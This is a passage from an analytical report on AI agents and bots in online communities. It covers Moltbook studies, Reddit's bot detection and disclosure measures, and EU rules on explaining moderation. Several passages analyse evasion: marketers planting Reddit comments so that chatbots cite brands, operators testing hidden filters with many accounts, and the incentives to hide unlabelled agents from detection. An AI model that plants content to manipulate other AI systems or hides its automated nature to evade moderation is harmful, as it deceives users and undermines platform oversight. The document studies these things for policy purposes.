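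Much of the problem on Moltbook may therefore be that agents did not see the criticism they received. Until March, the checklist had no step for checking replies to their own posts. The March version made this the first priority, but over the next four days authors took part in 12.7% of threads, compared with 13.1% before. Either the change needed more time or the missing step was only part of the explanation.

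The experiment shows that models can produce the language of correction, but a model can write "fair point" and then act as it did before. Controlled tests of norm learning are needed to find out whether criticism changes what an agent does next time.

### How agents talk about absent members

People also pass on reputations by talking about one another, so gossip might partly make up for karma's failures. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) defined gossip as a positive or negative judgement about a specific person or agent who isn't in the conversation. The study compared Moltbook with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board used by people, by having a language model classify 1,500 randomly chosen posts from each.

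Excluding talk about human celebrities, gossip made up 13.8% of PTT posts and 2.3% of Moltbook posts. More than half of the Moltbook sample consisted of token commands, and without them its figure rises to 5.3%. People therefore gossiped 2.6 to 6 times as often as agents did. About two-thirds of the agents' gossip was about other agents, and 22% was about their own owners.

Hua and colleagues then looked at replies to gossip. Among threads with at least one relevant reply, somebody disputed the original judgement in 65.1% of 169 human threads and 21.3% of 61 agent threads. Once a first reply had agreed with the judgement, nobody challenged it in 83.6% of agent threads, compared with 44.7% of human ones. Agent threads were also much shorter, which left less room for disagreement, but the first replies already differed, disputing the judgement in 26.0% of human threads and 6.6% of agent threads.

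A reputation that nobody disputes is less reliable, because a mistaken or malicious judgement can spread uncorrected. But agents based 36.8% of their judgements of other agents on a quotation or a document such as a log, while people on PTT did so in 8.7% of their judgements of peers. Nearly all of the human examples, however, came from a board about relationships, where people naturally describe what they saw or heard themselves.

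Human threads contained more disagreement than Moltbook threads, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Language models classified the threads, and Hua and colleagues adjusted the results to match two human annotators. Depending on the adjustment, human threads were 1.5 to 3.6 times as likely to contain a challenge.

### How much people steered the agents

All these comparisons assume that agents wrote what appeared on Moltbook, but an owner could tell an agent what to post at any time, and a security flaw in the first days let people post as any agent. Platformer found that many of the most popular screenshots of Moltbook, including one of an agent apparently publishing its owner's credit card details, were fake.

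Li tried to measure human steering from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, and human prompts should make those intervals less regular. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. Li classified the 15.3% of accounts with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a value above 1 as human-influenced. Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion about crustaceans, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous account.

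The test probably overstates how often people intervened, because an agent that wakes on schedule may decide not to post. If it posts on a random fraction q of its visits, the ratio is √(1 − q), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of them. An agent that posts on one visit in ten has a ratio of 0.95, close to the cut-off for human influence, even if its owner never intervenes.

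The heartbeat interval also changed from four hours to 30 minutes during the two weeks covered by Li's data. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for five days and then exactly every 30 minutes for another five would have a ratio of about 1.2, so Li's test would classify it as human-influenced even though it followed the heartbeat schedule exactly.

Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign of close human involvement. But Li also explains a high share of regular accounts over the next few days by saying they needed no manual reconnection, which conflicts with the first explanation.

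Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts and attributed it to scripts. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for anyone to do by hand. Somebody presumably still wrote or started the script, so "human-influenced" can mean anything from dictating a post to leaving a program running.

In the most striking case of apparent manipulation, four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those Li analysed, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, and Li concludes that one person controlled all four. That is plausible, but scripts run by different people could also comment within seconds of one another if they were watching the same feed. Li's text analysis found more variety in these comments than in ordinary ones, which Li acknowledges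 is evidence against a single operator.

The four accounts' share of the whole site was probably much smaller. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded 2.2 million comments on one day in early February, about five times as many as Li collected in two weeks.

Zerhoudi and colleagues go further and say that Moltbook had no bot farms, because almost every X account used to verify an agent was linked to only one agent. This is weak evidence, because one person can open many X accounts, and about 71% of the accounts used had neither a picture nor a description.

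### What survives the steering

The finding that votes and karma carried little information on Moltbook is well supported. Even if all 131,399 comments were missing from Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the share without an upvote would still be about 97%. The finding is less informative about agents themselves, because nobody knows how they would vote on a site with fewer scripts and less interference.

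The evidence for norms is more open to doubt, because scripts can produce recurring patterns and a few annoyed owners could have prompted the 305 complaints. Some agents very likely objected on their own, but the count can't show how many.

A few prolific accounts are less likely to explain the low rate of replies to challenges, because Zhang and colleagues excluded submolts where five authors wrote more than half of the nested replies. Their experiment doesn't depend on Moltbook's members, so its finding that models respond to criticism they can see is unaffected. In the gossip study, 140 accounts wrote the 239 relevant agent replies. If people dictated some of these, they probably look more like PTT's replies than they otherwise would, and the real difference between agents and people may be larger than the study found.

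The data in these studies end by mid-March 2026, except for De Marzo and colleagues' larger dataset, whose end date is unclear. The studies therefore describe Moltbook almost entirely before Meta bought it, with the models and instructions its agents used in the first seven weeks.

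## How platforms detect and restrict automated accounts

Most online communities want to know which of their members are software, although Moltbook welcomed automated accounts. Reddit changed its tools and rules several times in 2026 to label bots, remove them or stop them from reading the site. The word "bot" covers useful moderation tools, accounts that pass for people, and programs that only copy text. A measure against one kind often has little effect on the others.

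### Posts written for chatbots to quote

Chatbots have given marketers a new reason to post on Reddit under false pretences. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Reddit is among the sources chatbots cite most often, and that OpenAI and Google's parent company have deals to use its content. If a brand plants a comment that looks like a satisfied customer's, a chatbot may repeat it to people who never visit Reddit. Marketers call the wider practice of seeking mentions in chatbot answers generative engine optimisation. Researchers at Cornell Tech found that posts by ordinary users can manipulate the results of AI research tools.

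Shanzila Ahmed's startup, ReachLLM, creates Reddit content to get brands cited. She told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some posts within a day, and that Reddit had since removed some of them. By then, ChatGPT may already have recommended the brands to users. Ahmed responds to removals by continuing to post new material. Some of her customers also moderate subreddits they created, where they are responsible for removing advertising, including their own.

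None of this requires an AI agent, but a language model makes it easy to write many comments in different voices. Schroeder and colleagues warned in 2026 about AI personas that act in coordination. Each persona might look like an ordinary member, so a moderator who saw only one would have little evidence to act on.

Automated spam can also threaten a whole site. The link-sharing site Digg closed again soon after relaunching, and Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* attributes the closure to the kind of bot-driven spam Reddit now faces.

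Reddit earned $847 million of its $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from advertising, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), and it promotes itself as a place where real people talk. The company therefore has a strong reason to remove bots, but it also has a reason to publish large removal totals and say little about the bots it misses.

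### Labels for known bots, checks for suspected ones

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, published a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). He wrote that accounts using automation in permitted ways would carry an [App] label and that Reddit would continue to remove harmful bots. Reddit might also ask an account that looked automated to confirm that a person was behind it.

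Reddit has two labels for automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). "Developer Platform App" marks software built with Reddit's own tools, and "App" marks other automated accounts that developers have registered or Reddit has identified. From 31 March the labels appear on account profiles. Before that, Reddit labelled the content that apps posted. Readers may miss a label if they have to open a profile to see it, as some probably did with the climate bots of 2023.

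A label on an account also doesn't show which of its activity is automated. A moderator who writes every comment by hand might still be labeled for using a script to do repetitive chores. Reddit therefore encourages people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use.

Huffman said the human checks would be rare and would not affect most users. "Our aim is to confirm there is a person behind the account," he wrote in the announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Reddit can restrict an account that fails the check.

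The possible checks show different things. A passkey, a way to log in with a device one owns, requires someone to perform a physical action such as touching a sensor, but it doesn't show whether the same person has approved many other accounts. World ID, a service that scans people's faces and eyes, is meant to show that each account belongs to a different person without revealing a name. In March, Reddit was starting with passkeys and Face ID and considering World ID. It would use government identity documents only where the law required them, which Huffman called the "least preferred" option.

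None of these checks shows who wrote a post, and Reddit is not trying to find out. Huffman called writing with AI "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)", so Reddit left individual communities to decide whether to allow AI-written text.

Novaknown argues that the University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview would have passed a human-verification check, because each had a researcher behind it. That is probably right, but Novaknown also treats all the accounts as undetected, when Reddit had shadowbanned most of them by other means.

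An AI agent with a willing operator poses a similar difficulty, because the operator can confirm that a person exists and then let the agent keep choosing and writing its own posts. Huffman told members that Reddit would try to distinguish fully automated accounts from those that a person still meaningfully controls, but a passkey can't show how much control a person has. The check should work better against somebody with thousands of accounts, who would have to confirm each one, than against somebody with a single agent.

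Reddit also planned to make bots easier to report and to consider informal signals, such as a reply accusing an account of being a bot. Members know what is normal in their community, so they may notice things that software doesn't detect. But some members worried that people would use false accusations to burden anyone with an unpopular opinion. Reddit may receive few of these signals from communities that discourage public accusations, as r/changemyview seems to.

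### What Reddit's daily totals measure

Reddit said in its March announcement that it removed about 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone had seen them. PPC Land and some other outlets presented this as part of a crackdown, but PPC Land later corrected its article to say that removals on this scale were long-standing.

According to PPC Land (2026), Huffman wrote on 16 June that Reddit prevented up to 23 million views of spam a day and cancelled nearly 2 million inauthentic votes. On 6 July, the company said improved automated systems had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day between January and March. It also said it checked for suspicious signs as soon as somebody created an account, and used large language models to find coordinated behaviour and "artificial hype" that older systems had missed.

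The figure for views has to be an estimate, because it counts views that never happened. In *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, Hutchinson (2026) treats the figure as a sign of a significant increase in inauthentic activity. Reddit attributed the growth in detected spam mainly to better tools. Detections could rise because of more spam, better detection or a lower standard of proof, and the total alone doesn't show which.

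Reddit also reported that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. The Star and Hutchinson describe this as a change from a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) describes it as a change from the previous three months. Reddit can only measure exposure to spam it eventually recognises, so the figure excludes planted comments that nobody ever identifies, which are the kind a careful marketer wants to write.

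The totals suggest that much of the detection happens before an account posts. Each day, Reddit removed about four times as many accounts as the 25,000 posts and comments its newer systems caught, so most of those accounts can't have had a post or comment in that group. That fits Reddit's statement that it checks accounts at creation, although older systems and moderators will have caught other posts.

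The July announcement also covered hate and violence in English text, which Reddit said it now acted on less than five seconds after detection. That is too little time for a person to usefully review a decision. Overall, though, volunteer moderators accounted for more than 52% of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025.

### Software that reads for a rule's intent

In August, Reddit announced changes to the tools its moderators use. AutoModerator matches words and patterns, so it can't distinguish a joke from an insult. A new tool called Rules Hub uses a large language model to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rule. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reports that Reddit had tested the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities.

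Moderators still write the rules. They also choose whether the system removes suspected violations automatically or sends them for review, and they can inspect a log of what it did and why. Reddit made the tool available to new subreddits and planned a wider release later in 2026, but said it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

Moderators can test a rule on old posts before turning it on, which should reveal obvious mistakes. Past decisions are a poor standard for measuring accuracy, however, because moderators miss most violations. If a model flags an old comment that moderators left up, the comment may be a violation they overlooked, so someone has to read the cases where the model's results differ from the moderators' decisions.

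Rules Hub also needs a rule to interpret, so a model given only the published rules would have no particular reason to remove a comment for breaking an unwritten norm, such as r/AskReddit's norm against citing Wikipedia. Moderators who want the software to enforce such a norm will have to write it down, which could make some communities easier for newcomers to understand.

Reddit also wanted karma and account age to count for less, and planned to rely more on its built-in systems against abuse. Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026) describes karma as a barrier that has kept out many genuine new users. The change could help newcomers who have had no chance to earn karma, but it may also replace one hidden standard with another that is harder to act on. Users can earn karma in a less strict community, but they have no obvious way to improve an unfavourable rating from a system whose workings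 are secret.

### The end of RSS feeds and the public API

Reddit's autumn measures mostly restricted who could read the site. On 30 September it announced that it would stop supporting RSS feeds on 13 November. RSS lets people follow new posts in a separate reader, and Reddit said the feeds had become a common route for large-scale copying and automated abuse. Constantin (2026), in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*, reports that moderators who relied on feeds for alerts could switch to a Discord app, but other users got no replacement.

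Closing Reddit's RSS feeds may make its text harder to copy, but it does not directly stop automated accounts from joining discussions, because the feeds are read-only.

Reddit's public API, which lets programs read the site or post to it without going through its web pages, is due to end in March 2027, so the change will affect posting as well. Reddit plans to begin cutting off unregistered programs on 12 January and move the rest to its own Developer Platform. More than 14,000 apps and bots had registered to move by the end of September. Reddit offered $1,000 to each eligible app that completed the move, from a $1 million fund that could cover about 7% of those registered.

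This should help Reddit know who runs the bots that use its official tools. It helps less with agents that operate a web browser as a person would, which PPC Land places among the ambiguous accounts that might face a human check. Some developers who lose API access may therefore switch to browser agents, which are harder for Reddit to recognise.

AutoModerator could also no longer remove, filter or approve posts in new communities or in those that had never used it. Rules Hub and a tool called Automations took over by default. Some moderators replied that this would lead to more bans. They may have meant that a moderator who can't hold one kind of post from an account will ban the account instead, a much heavier sanction for what might be a small mistake.

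The latest change came at the end of October, when Reddit said it would require people to log in to read the site. *AI Is Forcing Reddit To Get Way Worse* (Gach, 2026) reports that tests would begin outside the United States before the end of the year and that the rule would apply to everyone from 2027. Huffman said the change would improve the experience for users, strengthen the advertising business and protect against bots that copy Reddit's data. *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) remarks that two of these three reasons seem believable.

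Mandatory login will also make hidden penalties harder to notice. People who suspect a shadowban can currently look for their profile in a private browser window, where they are logged out. Under the new rule, they would need a second account or a friend's help. If the bot that checks accounts on r/ShadowBan uses the public API, it may also have to move to the Developer Platform.

### The bots that members recognise

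Even if a platform could detect every automated account, it would still have to separate the useful ones from the harmful ones. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) shows how varied the known bots are. The study used two public rankings built from replies in which Reddit users call an account a "good bot" or a "bad bot". Only accounts with at least ten such votes qualified, which left 3,389 bots.

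Sun and colleagues measured 33 features of each bot's activity and kept the 23 that best distinguished the bots. These included how much a bot's reply times varied, how many subreddits it used, how varied its vocabulary was and which topics it wrote about. Software then grouped bots with similar features into 18 types. Some types focus on a subject such as gaming, programming or politics. Four deal with governance, moderation or practical services. One consists of conversational bots, many of which ran on GPT-2 and talked to one another in subreddits made for the purpose.

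The boundaries between the 18 types are blurred. The types averaged 0.245 on a standard scale from −1 to 1 that measures how much better each bot fits its own group than the nearest other group. A different analysis could reasonably group the same bots differently.

One of the features, hourly entropy, shows what such measurements can reveal. If pₕ is the share of an account's posts made in hour h of the day, a standard way to calculate it on a scale from 0 to 1 is

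H = −Σₕ pₕ log pₕ / log 24

H, the normalized entropy of an account's posts across the hours of the day, is 0 for a bot that posts at the same hour every day and 1 for a bot that posts equally at all hours. A person who spread their posts evenly over 16 waking hours would have an H of about 0.87. A value near 1 suggests that an account is automated, but a support account shared by staff in several time zones could have the same value.

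The number of active bots on Reddit peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit started charging for much of its API access in July 2023. Bots' submissions dropped almost to zero right after the charges took effect and only partly recovered. AutoModerator's activity grew to about ten times that of all the other bots combined. Sun and colleagues worry that relying on one central system leaves less room for tools that suit a particular community. The move to the Developer Platform could continue this centralization.

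Members had to recognise a bot before they could rate it, and language models have made bots harder to recognise, so the decline doesn't show that there is less automation on Reddit. Sun and colleagues say their data mostly cover long-lived, helpful bots and miss covert ones. They also compared bots only with other bots, so their features could not be used to estimate how often a detector would misclassify people as bots.

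### What each kind of signal can miss

Platforms publish little about how they detect bots, but the signals they do disclose fall roughly into four groups: account details, behaviour, connections and content.

Account signals include age, karma, the Contributor Quality Score and whatever Reddit checks at registration. They allow a platform to act before an account has posted, but they disadvantage newcomers, who have no history. They also work badly when an account changes owners. Novaknown describes an open trade in old accounts with karma, and a platform cannot judge the buyer of such an account by its record.

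A GPT-3 account on r/AskReddit was exposed in 2020 because it answered too quickly for a person. Reddit also uses posting speed to decide which accounts to check. Speed is much less useful for detecting an agent that reads a page, waits and writes one comment, and a person who pastes in prepared answers may look more automated than that agent.

Platforms can detect a campaign by looking for connections between accounts, even when no single post looks suspicious. The accounts might promote the same product or repeatedly vote for one another. But people also act together for innocent reasons, such as when a popular newsletter links to a thread and hundreds of its readers arrive at once. This method can't detect an agent working alone, which has no such connections.

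Readers rely on content to spot automated accounts, and language models can now compare far more of it than any moderator can. The models may find the same sales pitch in many different wordings, but they have less to compare when somebody plants a single well-written comment. Signs of AI writing don't prove that an account is automated, because Reddit lets people write with AI, and a person who used it to improve their English might produce the same signs as a bot.

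Moderators have fewer of these signals than Reddit does. In 2025, they complained that bot networks were using a new privacy setting to hide their posting histories. Reddit's software still has access to hidden histories, but a volunteer moderator can't easily check whether an account has posted the same story in five communities. One moderator suggested that accounts should be at least a year old before they could hide anything.

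Connections seem to matter most in cases of political influence. In October 2026, X suspended more than 13,000 accounts in networks linked to Iran, Russia and China, according to an Al Jazeera report cited by Novaknown. Novaknown found no report of Reddit taking down an influence operation between 2024 and 2026. Reddit removes about 13,000 accounts every three hours, so it may have removed some operations without announcing it. But its total doesn't separate political campaigns from crude spam, so it can't show whether Reddit found any campaigns.

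In 2018, Reddit banned 944 accounts tied to Russia's Internet Research Agency, an organisation that ran covert political campaigns online. The case provides rare evidence of how much routine moderation misses. Of the 282 accounts that had earned any karma, Reddit had removed 145 before its investigation began, so routine moderation had caught about half of the accounts that got any response from members. The true share may have been lower, because the count excludes accounts that the investigation never found.

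### How many flagged accounts are human

When bots are rare, many of the accounts that a detector flags as automated are human. Detectors of AI-written answers on Stack Overflow have the same problem. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 2% of which are bots, and its detector catches 95% of the bots but wrongly flags 1% of the people. It would flag 19,000 of the 20,000 bots and 9,800 of the 980,000 people, so about 34% of the flagged accounts would be human.

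In general, if a share b of accounts are bots, and the detector flags a share d of the bots and a share f of the people, then the human share of flagged accounts is

(1 − b)f / ((1 − b)f + bd)

The same detector gives very different results depending on how common bots are among the accounts it examines.

| Accounts that are bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Human share of flagged accounts |
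|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,750 | 9,950 | 68% |
| 2% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 1% |

One reason to check accounts at registration may be that a flag is more likely to be right then. Spammers create accounts in bulk, so bots are probably far more common among new accounts than among established ones. The same rule applied to long-standing members could flag mostly people. If only 2% of accounts are bots, the platform would have to reduce its false-flag rate from 1% to about 0.1% to keep people at 5% of flagged accounts.

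The consequences also depend on what the platform does after flagging an account. Suppose it asks all 28,800 flagged accounts to confirm that a person is behind them. If 95% of the people do so and 90% of the bots fail, the platform restricts 17,100 bots and 490 people. Fewer than 3% of the restricted accounts are then human, compared with 34% if it had restricted every flagged account immediately.

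That result depends on people being willing to take the test. Several Reddit users said they would leave rather than submit to mandatory identity checks. If a fifth of the wrongly flagged people refused or failed, the platform would restrict 1,960 of them, and their share of restricted accounts would rise to about 10%. If operators completed the test for half of the flagged bots, 9,500 bots would avoid restriction.

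Even if a detection system makes only a few thousand mistakes in a million, each one can be hard to correct. In the discussion of Reddit's March announcement, one user said she had lost her Instagram account after Instagram wrongly took her for a bot. She said she had sent videos of herself but could not get the account back or find a way to appeal to a person. This is one unverified report about another platform, so it doesn't show how common such errors are, but it helps explain why people worry about having to prove they are human after software has classified them as bots.

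Reddit reports removing 100,000 accounts a day but doesn't say how many belonged to people. At an error rate of 1%, 1,000 people would lose their accounts each day; at 0.01%, 10 would. Reddit also doesn't say how many of the nearly 2 million votes it cancelled were cast by people, and members are unlikely to notice when their votes are discarded.

The human checks could help fill this gap. In the illustration, 11,210 of the 28,800 flagged accounts (39%) pass, fairly close to the true human share of 34%. If Reddit published how many accounts it challenges and how many pass, outsiders could roughly estimate how often it flags humans by mistake. The estimate would be too high if many operators completed the check for their bots, and too low if many people refused it. It would also miss anyone whose account Reddit removed without offering a check.

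## Whether rules, penalties and automation should be disclosed

Someone whom Reddit mistakes for a bot can challenge the decision only if they know about it. Platforms have kept many scores and penalties secret to avoid helping spammers. European law now limits that secrecy, and lawmakers have also begun to require some automated accounts to identify themselves.

### Rules and thresholds

Communities hide two kinds of standard. A norm, such as r/AskReddit's norm against citing Wikipedia, describes what the community wants from a post. A karma threshold, such as a minimum of 50, is a proxy that moderators use because they expect accounts above it to post less spam.

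Spammers who learn a threshold can meet it and post the same spam. If they learn and follow a norm, such as not citing Wikipedia, the community at least gets posts that comply with it, although advertisers who know every norm can also disguise their advertisements better. Secrecy therefore makes more sense for thresholds and detection methods than for norms.

X argued for secrecy in a Dutch lawsuit over one user's moderation records. At a hearing in September 2025, it said malicious users could compare such records with the posts they concerned and work out which words its filters detect. In an expert opinion on the case, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) replied that the records contain the results of decisions, not the logic behind them. They argued that reconstructing a modern filter would take large-scale, repeated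 analysis, and that the filter would keep changing in the meantime.

Most people could not do that analysis, but an operator with many automated accounts might. In the earlier example, a member could work out an unwritten rule about eight features from replies and silence in about 34 posts. A ban would probably end the tests early if they all came from one account. With 34 accounts, each needs to post only once, so none breaks the rule twice. The operator can also keep testing after losing some accounts. The r/changemyview experiment lost most of its accounts to shadowbans and continued with the rest.

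Keeping a filter's rules secret may only delay an operator who can test them with many accounts, while a person with one account may never learn them. Secrecy still helps somewhat against such operators, because accounts that test a filter together tend to behave alike, and the platform can use that similarity to find them. If the platform published the filter's threshold, the operator would not need to run tests that risk exposing the accounts.

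Hidden penalties also harm members who have broken no rule. Nearly all the suspicions on r/ShadowBan were false. Suchow and colleagues found that the people who posted there had written about 56 million comments, an average of more than a thousand each, so many were probably established members. The researchers warn that people who believe a platform is biased against them may avoid posting some kinds of content, even if the belief is wrong.

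A notice such as "Your account doesn't have enough karma yet" can show an honest newcomer why a post disappeared and what to do next, without giving spammers a threshold to aim for. Communities can usually publish their norms in full. An AI agent can then read them before it posts, as Matplotlib's maintainers now expect, but it has little chance of following a norm that only the moderators know.

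### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to give a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict the user's content because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The requirement applies to removing or demoting content, stopping payments, and suspending accounts. If the platform has the user's electronic contact details, it must provide the statement no later than the date the restriction begins.

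The statement must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, and identify the law or term the platform relied on. It must also mention any use of automation and explain how to challenge the decision.

Recital 55, part of the Act's introduction, names shadowbanning as a restriction on visibility, according to the official text published by the Council of the EU. A platform that complies can still hide an account's posts, but it must tell the account holder.

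Article 17 makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The recital describes this as content spread by deliberately manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts.

Techdirt, a technology policy blog, objects that sites must now explain themselves to trolls and that Article 17 may effectively outlaw shadowbanning malicious users. That seems right for trolls who aren't selling anything. How much platforms lose by giving up shadowbans depends on whether shadowbans work better than open penalties. On Facebook, deleting a comment with a warning reduced later violations, while silently hiding one had no clear effect. But this is weak evidence about determined trolls, who may respond to a warning by opening another account.

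### Danny Mekić's case against X

In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, posted on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged it, and his account stopped appearing in searches.

X did not tell the user about the restriction, and he found out from other users. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) recounts that X replied to his questions a month later with a general statement about its automated systems. In January 2024, X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered the restriction and that X had since lifted it.

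Mekić brought two cases against X in the Amsterdam District Court. On 4 July 2024, the court ordered X under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to give him more of the data it held about him. On 5 July, it ruled that X had violated Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It also found that X had violated Article 12 by not giving users a single point of contact.

X argued that appearing in search was not essential to its service. The court disagreed, noting that Mekić's roughly 20,000 followers were a small fraction of X's users, so it mattered whether others could find him. X also argued that explaining every restriction would be disproportionate, but Article 17 contains no general exception on that ground. The court awarded Mekić $1.87, the part of his subscription fee for the period of the restriction.

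Judging by X's figures, the burden of explaining moderation actions may be manageable. Irion and colleagues report that X took about 4.53 million moderation actions in the Netherlands under its own terms between October 2024 and March 2025. About 4.42 million of these were automated measures against platform manipulation and spam. The rest came to roughly 116,000, or 640 a day, and software could write many of those explanations. But X might also owe reasons for some of the 4.42 million, because not all manipulation is commercial.

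The data case went on much longer. The court's order covered X's "reputation scores" for Mekić, the labels on his account and the account's entries in Guano, the system where X logs moderation actions. X faced a penalty of €4,000 a day until it complied. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, X offered him some information if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he refused. In March 2025, the court declined to lift the penalty.

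X also released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out. On 14 April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which had read the full version, ordered X to disclose most of them. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that X had to identify a concrete risk for each item it wanted to keep secret. X could not do so for its moderation labels or its spam-filter labels, some of which were out of date.

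The appeal court did let X withhold the exact times of automated actions and give only the day. Irion and colleagues had argued for full disclosure, but the court accepted X's argument that exact times would show how fast its systems react, which bots could exploit. The ruling suggests that a platform can tell someone how it has rated their account without revealing how its detection works.

Few users could repeat what Mekić did. He represented himself, and the dispute over his data took two and a half years. His restriction was also easy to prove, because anybody could search for his name. Leerssen points out that users would find it much harder to prove that a platform had merely ranked their posts lower.

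### Which shadowbanned accounts must receive reasons

Suppose Reddit shadowbans a person in the EU because a filter mistook their posts for spam. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, Reddit must tell them that other people can't see their posts, which rule it thinks they broke and why, whether software was involved, and how to complain. It owes no explanation to a seller who uses 500 fake accounts to advertise a shop, because that content is deceptive, high-volume and commercial. It still owes one to accounts that meet only some of those conditions.

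| Shadowbanned account | Deceptive | High-volume | Commercial | Must Reddit give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person mistaken for a spammer | No | No | No | Yes |
| 500 fake accounts advertising a shop | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 500 fake accounts supporting a political party | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Labelled AI agent that posts off topic twice a day | No | No | No | Yes |

The last column follows the article's wording. Leerssen notes that courts could interpret the exception more broadly if the duty became too onerous. On the narrow reading, Reddit might have owed the r/changemyview researchers reasons for all 21 shadowbans if they had been working from an EU country, because their comments were deceptive but not commercial.

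The exception can also keep notices from the people who most need them, because a platform that mistakes someone for a commercial spammer will send nothing. The exception doesn't legally apply to that person, but they would have to discover the shadowban before they could object. If the platform in the earlier illustration treated every flagged account as a commercial spammer, none of the 9,800 people it had wrongly flagged would be notified. Asking flagged accounts to confirm that a person is behind them would help, because anyone who received the request would know something was wrong.

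It is unclear how far Article 17 applies to individual subreddits. The article covers restrictions that a platform imposes because content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. Volunteer moderators make more than half of Reddit's removals, often to enforce their own community's rules or unwritten norms. Courts may have to decide whether those removals count as Reddit's.

In August 2026, the European Commission designated Reddit a very large online platform, a category for services that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month. Reddit had declared 57.2 million, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026). It must comply with the category's additional rules by the end of December. These include assessing risks to users' rights, undergoing independent audits and giving researchers access to data.

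The Commission can fine such platforms up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover. But Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that EU case law has not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the Act in court, so a Reddit user in another country can't count on getting the same result as Mekić.

The Commission has also pressed platforms to improve their complaints procedures. In November 2026, it made commitments by Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that people who challenge a removal or demotion on Facebook or Instagram will be able to explain their reasons in a text box and attach up to three files, though this helps only people who know about the penalty.

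### Laws on undisclosed bots

California's 2018 bot disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying or selling something or to influence their vote. An operator can comply by disclosing the bot clearly and conspicuously. The law defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person.

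Many of the accounts that cause problems in online communities fall outside that law. It would probably cover an automated account that poses as a satisfied customer, but not a marketer who pastes in AI-written comments by hand. The r/changemyview accounts argued with people about their opinions. They sold nothing and mostly didn't try to influence votes. Neither Tom nor MJ Rathbun had a commercial or electoral purpose.

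Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader in that it applies regardless of the operator's motive. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that year postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not move this date.

The article also requires organisations to disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

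It is less clear who must comply when somebody sets up an agent at home. A company may have trained the model, volunteers may have written the software that runs it, and the operator may have written the agent's personality file. Any of them might be the provider of the system. An agent that replies to a forum member seems to be interacting directly with a person, but one that adds an article to Wikipedia may not be.

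### When a label gets an agent removed

Disclosure rules work badly if honest operators lose their accounts and dishonest ones keep theirs. For example, Mastodon.social suspended an agent called Andy after it had labelled itself as a bot and described its operator. An unlabelled agent that posted the same things might have kept its account.

A simple calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose an account that stays up is worth v to its operator. A community accepts a labelled agent with probability a, an unlabelled agent escapes detection with probability s, and an operator caught hiding an agent pays an extra cost c. Labelling is then worth av on average, and hiding is worth sv − (1 − s)c. Labelling is the better choice only if

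c > v(s − a) / (1 − s)

If a community bans all AI agents, a labelled agent has no chance of being accepted. Reddit's filters missed 13 of the 34 accounts on r/changemyview, so a rough estimate of a hidden agent's chance of escaping detection is 38%. At that rate, an operator who cares only about the result will hide the agent unless the loss from getting caught exceeds about 60% of the account's value. Often the only loss is the effort of registering again. If the community accepted 40% of labelled agents, labelling would be better even with no penalty for hiding.

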